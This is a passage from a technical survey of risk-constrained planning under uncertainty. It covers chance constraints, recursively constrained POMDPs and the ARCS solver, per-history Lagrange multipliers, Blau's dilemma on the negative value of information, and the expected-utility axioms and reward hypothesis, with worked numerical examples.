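So the new constraint can detect risks that don't show up in the average. However, its tolerance ε limits only how often the agent may hold an unsafe belief, not how unsafe that belief may be. With ε = 0.15, the policy would still pass if continuing after a bad reading were certain to fail, which would raise its execution risk to 12.7%.

Risk can also build up over many steps. If a robot takes ten independent steps with a 4% risk each, every belief assigns 96% probability to the safe states, so the plan satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.95, even when ε = 0. Its execution risk, however, is 34%. Raising δ to 0.995 would keep the total risk over ten steps within 5%, by Boole's inequality, but it would again divide the allowed risk equally among the steps, which is wasteful. Zhitnikov and Indelman say that their constraint is very close to a chance constraint when ε = 0, but this holds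 only if the designer accounts for the number of steps when choosing the thresholds.

Their constraint is faster to evaluate because the planner samples possible sequences of observations and can stop as soon as the answer is certain. With ε = 0.05 and 100 equally weighted samples, for example, it can reject an action at the sixth unsafe sequence or accept it at the ninety-fifth safe one. Unlike RAO*, it needs no further check. The method also works with continuous states and observations, and with measures other than the probability of safety, such as how far into an obstacle the robot is likely to go.

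In simulations of navigation and target tracking, their algorithms were much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and avoided collisions equally well. These results are good evidence that the method is fast, but they give less support to the objection to averaging, because agents with the new constraint were no safer.

### A planner that can stop at any time

An agent that plans as it moves may have to act before its search is complete. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) argue that this is a problem for planners that search for the multiplier λ during simulation, including those of Lee and colleagues and of Jamgochian and colleagues. These planners are guaranteed to meet their limit only once the search has converged, which in theory takes infinite time, so if the agent interrupts them, the action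 they recommend may break the limit.

Their own planner also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. The planner removes an action as soon as it violates the constraint on beliefs, so the tree contains only actions that have passed so far. It also checks the belief just after an action, before the next observation arrives, so that observation can't make the action look safe if the agent had to take a large risk to get it.

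When a planner removes a dangerous action, it also needs to correct the estimated values of earlier steps, because the action's rewards may already have raised them. Suppose the planner has simulated a first move ten times. Six of those simulations continued with a safe action worth 10 and four with a dangerous one worth 30, so the first move has an average value of 18. If the planner removed only the dangerous action, it might still choose the first move because of rewards that the agent will never collect. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner also removes those four simulations, which lowers the value to 10.

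In their simulations, the planner chose much safer actions than the baseline even after very few passes through the tree, and these actions also scored better on the agent's own objective. They prove that one version of the algorithm converges in probability at an exponential rate as the search continues.

The guarantee at any earlier moment covers only the part of the tree the planner has explored. If a dangerous reading has a 10% chance of occurring and the planner has sampled twenty readings, there is a 12% chance that none of them was dangerous. An agent that acted then could take a step its planner would have rejected a moment later.

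## A rover in a cave that keeps its limit only on average

Zhitnikov and Indelman objected that a chance constraint averages over everything the agent may later observe. A limit on expected cost averages in the same way, and Ho and colleagues showed the consequences in an example small enough to solve by hand. Their rover's expected wheel damage must not exceed 5. Its best plan within that limit is to drive into a tunnel even after its sensor reports rocks there.

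### The counterexample

Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks costs 10. The rover can take tunnel B straight away, which earns 10 and always costs 5. Or it can drive up to tunnel A at no cost and take a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. Entering A then earns 12, at an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports clear ground. The two reports are equally likely.

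A rover that enters A whatever the sensor reports therefore has an expected cost of

$$0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5$$

which just meets the limit. The result could hardly be different, because a rover that ignores its sensor faces the same one-in-two chance of rocks as a rover without one. No other permitted policy earns as much as 12, so this is the optimal policy of the C-POMDP.

Half the time, the rover gets a report of rocks and drives in at an expected cost of 8, even though another action would keep its expected cost within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and blame the formulation, not the solvers. The limit applies only at the first belief, so the low cost after a good reading offsets the high cost after a bad one. Banning random choices would not help, since the policy here is already deterministic.

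As in the network example, the planner cannot solve the two branches separately because they share a limit. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires that after any first decision, the remaining decisions are optimal for the resulting situation. Dynamic programming depends on that principle because it solves the last decisions first and uses those solutions to choose the earlier ones.

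Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, had already found the problem for agents that can see the state. He pointed out that constraints on each sample path (each actual run) avoid it. Ho and colleagues consider such constraints too conservative when the state is hidden. In the cave, one in five reports of clear ground is wrong and rocks count as 10 toward the limit, so a limit of 5 on every run would rule out tunnel A entirely.

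### Planning again after the reading

A plan is time consistent if the agent has no reason to question it later. The cave policy is not time consistent if the limit stays at 5. A rover that solved the problem again after a report of rocks would find that entering A has a cost of 8, and would choose the lower-cost action.

That may look like a repair, but Ho and colleagues found that replanning earned less than either of the other policies:

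| Rover's behaviour | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the original plan | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| Plans again after the reading | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| Takes tunnel B at once | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The first cost is above 5 only because of chance variation over 1,000 simulated runs. The middle row is consistent with a lower-cost action that costs about 5 and earns nothing. The replanning rover drives to tunnel A for a reward that it will forgo half the time, and it would have taken tunnel B if its planning had accounted for this.

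Limits on the probability of failure have the same weakness. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) points out that a chance constraint on the final state can be written as an expectation constraint, and shows that adding such a constraint makes the problems solved at later times inconsistent with the first one. The network operator who replans with a fresh 5% limit after a bad reading has the same problem as the rover.

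### A budget for every history

Ho and colleagues' remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), which applies the limit after every history of actions and observations that the agent may reach:

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^{t}\,V_C^{\pi}(b_t)\le \hat c\qquad\text{for every } t$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the steps already taken, $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost of the remaining steps, and $\hat c$ is the designer's limit. An agent can check this by subtracting expected costs from a running budget that starts at $\hat c$, as Kim and colleagues do with their "admissible cost". The expected cost of the remaining steps must never exceed the remaining budget.

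Kim and colleagues' solver uses the budget only as a guide towards a policy that meets the limit on average. Ho and colleagues instead include the budget in the problem definition, so a policy that exceeds it anywhere is not a solution.

The rover would reach tunnel A with its whole budget of 5. It would be allowed to enter after a report of clear ground, at an expected cost of 2, but not after a report of rocks. Going to A to look would earn it about 6, so it takes tunnel B, which earns 10. Without a sensor it could have entered A and earned 12, so under these limits information can reduce what an agent earns.

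Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the new problem's limits, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. They argue that a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and once the agent draws one and acts on it, that policy must meet the limits by itself. Every policy in the mixture must therefore be permitted, and the best of them earns at least as much as the mixture. In the rescue example, this requirement would rule out tossing a coin between staying outside and taking the main hall, because the robot would exceed its 5% allowance as soon as it committed to the hall.

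The RC-POMDP also obeys Bellman's principle if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. The belief alone isn't enough. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why with a small example. An agent with a budget of 1 unit can reach the same place by an action that uses none of the budget or by one that uses all of it. A risky action there uses 1 unit, so the agent can stay within budget only if it arrived by the first action, and its position alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

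One remaining weakness is that the budget subtracts the loss the agent expected when it acted, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that later observations cannot correct this. If the rover crosses ground with an even chance of rocks and a wheel inspection then finds no damage, its budget is still 5 lower. Ho and colleagues expect that a formulation that used such evidence would be less conservative but harder to solve.

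The difficulty disappears if the agent can see how much of its budget it has used. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state of a POMDP and subtracts what each turn actually uses, such as tokens or calls to outside software. The agent reads the remaining budget as part of the text it observes. During training, however, exceeding the budget changes the agent's reward, so the design still relies on a penalty to keep the agent within its limit.

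### The ARCS algorithm

To solve RC-POMDPs, Ho and colleagues wrote Anytime Recursively Constrained Search (ARCS). Before the search, it computes a policy that keeps expected cost as low as possible. It then grows a tree in which each node holds a belief, the remaining budget, and the number of further steps for which the policy is sure to stay within that budget. The search repeats three operations:

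1. It picks an action and an observation, half the time at random and half the time by a rule that favours high rewards. It adds the resulting belief to the tree and assumes that the agent follows the lowest-cost policy from there.
2. It works back to the start. At each node, it selects the action with the highest reward among those whose expected cost fits the budget. If none fits, it selects the one with the lowest cost.
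3. It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget, along with actions that are certain to earn less than a permitted alternative.

The tree can't contain every future, so ARCS needs a guarantee for what happens beyond its edges. It takes the largest expected cost, $C_{\max}$, that the lowest-cost policy can incur in one step, and assumes the worst at every step. If the remaining budget is $d$, the policy is certain to stay within it for the largest $k$ that satisfies

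$$C_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\le d$$

With $C_{\max}=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.95$, a budget of 3 lasts at least 27 steps, and a budget of 4 never runs out because the discounted worst-case costs add up to at most 4.

If ARCS stops with a policy that is safe for ever in this sense, the policy meets every limit and its reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. But ARCS may never stop. Its test is sufficient but not necessary, and Ho and colleagues note that for some problems no search can find a permitted policy in finite time, even if one exists. While ARCS is still running, a user can't tell whether the search is slow or the problem has no solution.

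The user can instead ask for limits that hold for a fixed number of steps. ARCS then always finishes, but its policy may no longer be close to the best, because the agent falls back on the lowest-cost policy wherever it finds no permitted action. Ho and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise because an agent that has broken its limits should, in their view, fail gracefully. ARCS also handles only one kind of cost at a time.

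### What the solvers earned

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, a leading solver for ordinary C-POMDPs. They tested both on the counterexample, a larger cave with three tunnels, a problem about listening for a tiger behind one of two doors, and several versions of a problem about collecting rock samples. Each solver had five minutes to plan.

| Problem | Limit | CGCP reward | CGCP cost | CGCP violations | ARCS reward | ARCS cost |
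|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 5 | 12.00 | 5.19 | 51% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 50% | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69 | 3.00 | 75% | −5.75 | 2.98 |
| Samples, 4 rocks | 1 | 10.43 | 0.51 | 51% | 6.52 | 0.52 |
| Samples, 7 rocks | 1 | 11.98 | 1.00 | 41% | 11.77 | 0.95 |
| Samples, 8 rocks | 1 | 10.78 | 0.95 | 36% | 6.61 | 0.96 |

ARCS had no violations on any of these problems. In the version with three tunnels, the most rewarding tunnel had an 80% chance of rocks, and going through it had an expected cost well above the limit. CGCP took that tunnel in 51% of runs, even after seeing rocks, and took a safer one in the rest. ARCS never entered it and used its readings to choose between the other two. On the largest problem, with about 248,000 states, both solvers ran short of time and sent the agent straight to the exit.

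A violation here means the running budget fell below zero during the run. It doesn't directly measure damage. In the counterexample, if the rover enters A after a report of rocks, its budget falls from 5 to −3 and the run counts as a violation, even if the report was wrong and the tunnel is clear. If it enters after a report of clear ground, it has 3 left and the run doesn't count as a violation, even if the rover hits rocks and takes 10 in damage.

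ARCS was bound to do well by that definition, because it enforces the rule that the violation rate measures. The average costs are a more independent check, and they are nearly the same for both solvers in five of the six problems. ARCS reduced expected damage only in the cave with three tunnels, where it also left more than half of its allowance unused. In the tiger problem, each listen adds 1 to the cost, so a violation means the agent listened too long. CGCP's agent exceeded that budget three times out of four and earned more, probably because it opened the wrong door less often.

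Ho and colleagues also ran a version of CGCP that replanned at every step with its updated budget. The reward fell in most of the problems, as in the counterexample. They report that violations fell too, but in the problem with four rocks, replanning raised violations from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.66. The results support their claim that replanning does not reliably fix the problems caused by a limit on the average.

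### The case for the original plan

Some researchers see nothing wrong with the rover's first plan. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012) asked why later decisions should have to solve the same problem as the first. They proved that the original policy remains optimal at every state it can reach, as long as the constraint changes along the way. In the cave, the limit would become 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground. With a limit of 8, entering A is the right choice, so a rover that planned again would still enter.

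Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, turned this idea into a planning method. Like Ho and colleagues, they add the remaining allowance to the state, but their planner can raise or lower the allowance after each random event as long as the expected change is zero. Moving from 5 to either 8 or 2 with equal probability meets that condition, so the policy that enters A in every case is time consistent after all.

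A fixed penalty also removes the inconsistency. A rover that maximises its reward minus λ times its cost has no limit to divide among the branches, so its best plan stays best as long as λ stays the same. The inconsistency returns if the planner recalculates λ from the same limit at every step.

Time consistency alone therefore doesn't settle whether the rover should enter. It requires the rover to carry the right allowance, and the two sides disagree about whether that allowance may grow after bad news. Ho and colleagues reply to Chong and colleagues that if the allowance can grow, the branches still depend on one another, because the planner has to decide how much each branch gets. This makes the plan harder to compute, but it doesn't determine what the rover ought to do.

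For an operator with a thousand rovers, the original plan is better. The expected total damage is 5,000 whether they all follow that plan or all take tunnel B, but the original plan earns 12,000 instead of 10,000. It also meets the limit on average damage that the operator asked for. Such limits are still common. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, evaluates its policies by their expected total cost.

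An operator with one rover may reasonably disagree. Under the original plan, the rover has an even chance of taking 10 in damage or none, while in tunnel B it takes exactly 5. If 10 is enough to disable the rover, tunnel B is clearly safer. But then the designer was wrong to treat losing a rover as only twice as bad as wearing down its wheels. The designer could state the requirement directly by limiting the probability of losing the rover. The recursive limits don't express that requirement, because they also restrict only expected damage and would let a rover without a sensor take the same even chance.

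A better argument for recursive limits is that many agents will not stick to their first plan. Online planners usually search again at every step, and a human operator who sees a report of rocks may well stop the rover. A designer who expects either can't count on earning 12. The realistic choice is between earning about 6 and earning 10 in tunnel B, and solving an RC-POMDP gives the plan that earns 10.

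*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) suggests a compromise for agents that can see the state. It gives each possible next state an allowance equal to the lowest cost achievable from there plus an equal share of whatever allowance is left over. The average of these allowances over the next states equals the running budget of Ho and colleagues, and any policy that stays within them also meets the overall limit.

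The rule applies to the cave if we treat each reading as a next state. If the lower-cost action after a report of rocks costs 5, the lowest achievable costs are 5 after that report and 2 after a report of clear ground, which average 3.5. This leaves 1.5 of the original limit of 5. Adding 1.5 to each lowest cost gives an allowance of 6.5 after a report of rocks and 3.5 after a report of clear ground. Entering after a report of rocks, at an expected cost of 8, is still forbidden. To permit it, the designer would have to raise the overall limit to 6.5, compared with 8 under the recursive rule and 5 under the plain average.

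### A multiplier for every history

Lee and colleagues' tree search has a related problem because it uses the same multiplier λ throughout the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single multiplier can steer the search away from the best plan.

Suppose an agent with a cost limit of 1 can stop at once and earn 1 at no cost. If it goes on, it can turn left for a reward of 8 and a cost of 1, or right for a reward of 20 and a cost of 2. Turning left is the best single plan within the limit, but no single λ makes the search choose it. The search favours turning right when λ is below 9.5 and stopping when λ is above 9.5, much as the rescue robot's penalty missed the side passage. Using a different λ at each decision solves the problem. With λ = 5 at the start, going on and turning left scores 3, which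 beats the 1 for stopping. With λ = 15 at the turn, left scores −7 and right scores −10, so the agent turns left.

Stocco and colleagues therefore give every history in the tree its own multiplier. A new history starts with the multiplier of the one before it. After each simulation, the planner raises a history's multiplier if the estimated cost from that point exceeds the remaining budget and lowers it if the estimate is below the budget. The remaining budget follows the same rule as in an RC-POMDP, and Stocco and colleagues note that their method could also plan online for RC-POMDPs. But the method currently uses the budgets to guide the search and doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to them.

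They tested the change on three problems and counted a run as a violation if its cost had exceeded the limit by the end:

| Problem | Violations, one multiplier | Violations, local multipliers | Reward, one multiplier | Reward, local multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59% | 27% | −4.83 | −16.17 |
| Light and cliff | 10% | 2% | 30.31 | 28.00 |
| Carbon storage | 80% | 90% | 3.90 | 3.93 |

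Of the three problems, local multipliers succeeded most clearly in the second, in which an agent looks for a lit area near a cliff. The planner chose the safe first move of 5 in 82% of runs, up from 65%, and the loss of reward was well within the margin of error. In the tiger problem, a single multiplier had already kept the average cost at 0.66, below the limit of 0.9. Local multipliers reduced the cost to 0.30, but the agent earned a much lower reward.

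The carbon storage results come from only ten runs each, so the difference in violations is a single run. The limit there was zero, and Stocco and colleagues explain that one high multiplier is enough when no cost is acceptable anywhere. They also warn that local multipliers can take longer to converge, because each must do so separately.

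## A planner that would pay not to take a test

Under Ho and colleagues' recursive limits, the rover in the cave would have earned more without a sensor. Almost fifty years earlier, *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave a similar example, in which a decision maker under a chance constraint assigns a negative value to free information and so would pay not to receive it.

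### A free test that lowers the gain

Suppose a planner can go ahead with a project that earns 10 whether or not it later fails. The probability of failure is 8%, which is below the limit of 10%, so the planner goes ahead. Someone then offers it a free test. The result is good three times in four, which lowers the probability of failure to 2%, and bad one time in four, which raises it to 26%. The average is still 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 26% = 8%.

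If the risk limit applies again after the test, the planner has to stop after a bad result, and its expected gain falls from 10 to 7.5. It would therefore pay up to 2.5 to avoid the test. If the limit applies only before the test, the planner can go ahead whatever the result, because the plan as a whole has a risk of 8%. The test then doesn't lower the expected gain, but one time in four the planner proceeds at a known risk of 26%.

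A planner with a penalty weight of λ = 100 and no limit values the untested project at 10 − 100 × 0.08 = 2. After a good result, the project is worth 8. After a bad one, it is worth −16, so the planner drops it and gets 0. The project with the test is therefore worth 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the planner would pay up to 6 − 2 = 4 for the test.

| Rule | Value without test | Value with test | Worth of the test | Execution risk with test |
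|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit, renewed after the test | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 1.5% |
| 10% limit, applied only beforehand | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Penalty weight of 100 | 2 | 6 | +4 | 1.5% |

The first and third planners both go ahead with the project when the probability of failure $p$ is below 10%, where 10 − 100$p$ is positive, and stop when it is above 10%. There is a tie at exactly 10%. Both go ahead if there is no test or the result is good, and stop if the result is bad. An observer who saw only these decisions could not tell the planners apart, but one would pay for the test and the other would pay to avoid it.

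### Why a limit can make ignorance pay

The difference comes from how each planner's value depends on $p$:

$$V_{\text{penalty}}(p)=\max\{0,\;10-100p\},\qquad V_{\text{limit}}(p)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if } p\le 0.10\\ 0 & \text{if } p>0.10\end{cases}$$

A test replaces one probability with several possible ones that average to the original. The penalty planner's value falls in a straight line and then stays level at 0. This curve is convex, so the average of its values at several points is never below its value at their average. Spreading out the probabilities therefore can't hurt this planner. The other planner's value drops from 10 to 0 at the limit, so a test that might move the probability past the limit can leave that planner worse off.

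The same test can also be valuable under a renewed limit. A limit of 5% rules out starting the project untested, so the test raises the planner's expected gain from 0 to 7.5. This planner will therefore take a test to get under the limit, but avoids tests when it is already under it.

If the planner can choose its sensors, it also has a reason to prefer poor ones. Suppose a project has a 20% risk of failure and the limit is 10%. A perfect test would let the planner go ahead 80% of the time and never fail. A test that caught only 56% of the coming failures, with no false alarms, would lower the risk after a clear result to about 10%, which would let the planner go ahead 89% of the time. The planner would choose the worse test, with an execution risk of about 9%.

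The usual argument that free information can't hurt assumes that an agent can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that this assumption matters for agents that hold a set of probability distributions and rank each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Free information can make such an agent worse off if the agent has to act on it, but not if the agent can fall back on a policy that ignores it. A renewed limit removes that fallback because it doesn't permit the plan "go ahead whatever the result".

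### Blau's dilemma and the replies

Blau's result was 0 > EVSI > EVPI. The expected value of sample information (EVSI), such as that from an imperfect test, was negative, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was even lower. The project reproduces the negative values but not their order. A perfect test would reduce its expected gain to 9.2, a smaller loss than the imperfect test causes.

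The example of a heating-oil company illustrates both parts. Suppose demand is 100 in 95% of winters and 300 in the other 5%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of a shortage. Without a forecast, it makes 100 every year. With a perfect forecast, and the 5% limit applied again after each forecast, it must make 300 before every cold winter, so average production rises to 110. Now suppose a weaker forecast gives a warning in only 2% of years and is right half the time. Without a warning, the risk of a cold winter would still be about 4%, so the company would make 300 only after warnings, and production would average 104. The company would therefore prefer no forecast to the weak one, and the weak one to the perfect one.

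Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They referred to results that Blau "believes" lead to a dilemma, and complained that he had only sketched his wider objections about Bayesian and classical statistics.

In their earlier *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues distinguished total probability constraints from conditional ones, and this distinction largely explains the effect. A total constraint limits the probability of failure over everything that might happen, while a conditional constraint limits it given what the planner has observed so far. They also described "clairvoyant" decision rules, which can depend on every random quantity in the problem, and recommended them for working out the value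 of information. This works well with a total constraint, because a clairvoyant planner can still follow any ordinary rule. But with a conditional constraint, each new observation adds a limit the planner must meet, so a clairvoyant planner may do worse than an ordinary one.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson criticized chance constraints more broadly in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared these constraints with recourse models, in which the planner pays to correct whatever goes wrong. They argued that the two approaches can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent.

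Suppose a shop buys stock at 1 per unit, can't sell what is left over, and pays 20 per unit in emergency costs if it runs short. The order with the lowest expected cost leaves a 5% chance of a shortage, and a chance constraint that caps this probability at 5% gives the same order. If the emergency cost falls to 10, the lowest-cost order leaves a 10% chance of a shortage, but the constraint still caps it at 5% because the cap doesn't depend on the emergency cost.

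Hogan and colleagues called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied them with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics had wrongly analysed their own artificial example. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and colleagues answered that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

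A narrower dispute was over whether a utility function could remove Blau's anomaly. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan derived the value of sample information for both kinds of model. Information had a normal value in his version of the chance-constrained problem. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse”* (1987) that Jagannathan's utility function produced a different problem, so the result did not refute Blau. In *Response*, Jagannathan offered a counterexample and said LaValle had relied on a misstated result. Nau then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

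The project supports LaValle's general point. A planner with a penalty of 100 makes the same decisions about the project as a planner with the 10% limit, and it gives the test a sensible value. But this doesn't change what the planner with the limit would pay.

### Fixed at the outset or renewed

A designer who wants a hard limit has to decide when it applies. A limit applied only at the outset never gives information a negative value, because the planner can always keep its original plan. But it lets the planner go ahead after the bad result, when the risk is 26%. A planner restarted at that point would refuse the risk, just as the rover in the cave dropped its plan when it planned again after a report of rocks.

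With a renewed limit, the planner stops whether or not anyone restarts it, but a planner that takes this into account when planning has a reason to avoid the test. The penalty planner takes every free test and bases its decisions only on its present belief, but it has no hard limit on its risk. No rule in the example has all three properties.

The choice matters less if the planner doesn't control what it observes. A renewed limit is then safer, because it stops the planner after bad news and the planner can't avoid the news. If the planner can turn its head, switch off a sensor or skip an inspection, the designer has to consider whether the limit encourages it to do so.

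### A limit and the axioms of expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states them as follows. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option, C. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

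A risk limit set at the start breaks the last two. The original project earns 10 at a risk of 8%. Two alternatives are a safe project that earns 5 at no risk and a bold one that earns 30 at a risk of 20%. Under a 10% limit, the planner ranks the original first, the safe project second and the bold one last.

Continuity requires some lottery between the original and the bold project to be exactly as good as the safe project. A lottery with a one-in-six chance of the bold project has a risk of exactly 10% and earns 13.3 on average, so the planner prefers it to the safe project. With any greater chance of the bold project, the lottery's risk exceeds the limit, and the planner ranks it below the safe project. No lottery is equally good, so the planner's preferences violate continuity.

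The planner also violates independence. It prefers the safe project to the bold one. If a fair coin decides whether it carries out the chosen project or does nothing, the safe project earns 2.5 on average, while the bold one earns 15 at a risk of 10%, which is within the limit. The planner now prefers the bold project, although the only change was to add the same chance of doing nothing to both.

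Bowling and colleagues make the same two points with a constrained agent that chooses left or right twice. Their independence example works and requires that going right twice be allowed, but their continuity example mistakenly treats going right twice as a violation of the constraint. The continuity argument holds if going left twice is used instead.

An agent that tolerates risk up to 10% and not beyond has to give up independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner gave up continuity in 1953 to allow several kinds of utility at once. Giving up continuity alone lets an agent rank options first by risk and use the gain only to break ties, but such an agent would refuse the original project because doing nothing has a lower risk.

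Independence is also the axiom most closely connected with information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* credits Wakker with showing how violating it can make an agent averse to information. Roughly, independence lets an agent decide what to do after each possible test result separately, and those decisions together form the best overall plan. Under the fixed limit, the agent can't decide separately because all the results share one allowance.

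A renewed limit can satisfy all four axioms if the planner's preferences are over histories, meaning everything it observes and does. For example, the planner could subtract 20 for going ahead after seeing a bad result. It would then maximise an ordinary expected utility and still give up as much as 2.5 to avoid the test. The classical result does not apply because the planner's reward depends on what it knows as well as on what happens to the project. So an agent can be averse to information without violating the axioms.

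### Whether one reward is enough

These questions matter for artificial agents because most designers state a goal as a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be captured as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In 2021 Silver and colleagues proposed the related hypothesis that reward is enough, meaning that intelligence and its abilities all serve to maximise reward.

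Bowling and colleagues defend a conditional version of Sutton's claim. The four axioms already guarantee some reward: after each step, pay the agent the change in its utility. But that reward may depend on the agent's entire history. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

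$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ the rest of the history, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor for that step. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out, their result covers partially observable environments and policies that use the whole history.

They conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic can accept the mathematics and conclude instead that their notion of a goal is too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans toward the critic's view. It argues that a single reward rules out incomparable goals, which an agent can't rank at all, and incommensurable ones, which have no common measure. It recommends only that designers be aware of these restrictions and open to other ways of describing goals.

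*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more exact limit on what rewards can do when an agent can see the state and has several reward functions to balance. It proves that if a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the required order, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. For example, if an agent must maximise one reward as long as another reaches a threshold, no single Markov reward gives the same ranking unless the problem is degenerate, for instance because every policy reaches the threshold.

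No single penalty weight λ reproduces the planner's preferences among these projects. Under the fixed 10% limit, the planner prefers the original project, with a gain of 10 and a risk of 8%, to testing first and stopping after a bad result, with a gain of 7.5 and a risk of 1.5%. Subtracting a penalty of λ times the risk gives that order only if λ is below 38.5. The planner also prefers the safe project to the bold one, and the penalty gives that order only if λ is above 125.

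Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is a high standard. Under a weaker standard, the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, and they show that some Markov reward can do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. A designer could therefore get the rescue robot to use the side passage by rewarding it for going there. But the designer would already have to know that the side passage was the right route, which is what the planner is meant to work out. Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard by arguing that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies the algorithms do find.

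Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for risk aversion. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce such a curve over every possible run, because it can only rescale the total or add a constant.

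Part of the problem is what the reward can depend on. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high but steady total. Its best second move depends on whether the first step earned 0 or 1, and adding that result to the state solves the problem. Adding the test result to the state likewise works for the renewed limit, but not for the fixed limit, because the risk permitted after a bad result depends on runs that never happened, which no record of the actual run contains.

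### Limits as duties

Another answer to Blau is that a limit was never meant to describe preferences, which the history of chance constraints supports. Charnes and colleagues recall that the method began with Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule heating oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. As a major supplier of a nationally important product, the company had a policy of meeting all demand, but in some weather it could not. The chance constraint turned that policy into a requirement to meet demand almost all of the time.

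On this view, the axioms apply to the company's preferences, and the limit only restricts its options. A company that maximises expected profit can satisfy every axiom and still want to avoid an inspection if a bad result would force it to close a plant. This is an ordinary conflict between an operator and a regulator, not a sign of irrationality.

The test's negative value also doesn't include the benefit to the people the limit protects. In the project, the test reduces the gain by 2.5 and lowers the risk of failure from 8% to 1.5%. Anyone who would give up more than 38.5 to prevent one failure should want the planner to take the test. Similarly, the oil company's perfect forecast raises the company's costs but helps its customers, because average production rises by a tenth and the shortages end.

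This is a good defence of the planner's rationality, but it doesn't justify the design. A regulator who wants fewer failures has no reason to write a rule that rewards operators for not looking. An autonomous planner would respond to the same incentive, perhaps by choosing a route with fewer sensor readings, which an engineer could easily miss.

The simplest fix is to require the test as well. The planner must then take it and stop after a bad result, so it earns 7.5 at a risk of 1.5%. But a designer can't require every test, since even free tests take time, and a planner that kept testing might never start the project. The designer has to choose which tests to require by judging how much delay or lost gain a lower risk is worth.

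## Robots that weigh the worst outcomes

A limit on execution risk counts all failures equally, however severe. For a delivery robot, scraping a wall counts the same as driving into a canal. A designer who wants to distinguish them can use a risk measure that reflects the severity of a failure as well as its probability.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance, is the loss at which the worst outcomes begin. If $X$ is the loss from a run and α is the fraction of runs that the designer counts as the worst, then

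$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf\{x : P(X\le x)>1-\alpha\}$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) wrote CVaR, the average loss within that worst fraction, as a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf_{w}\left\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,0)\big]\right\}$$

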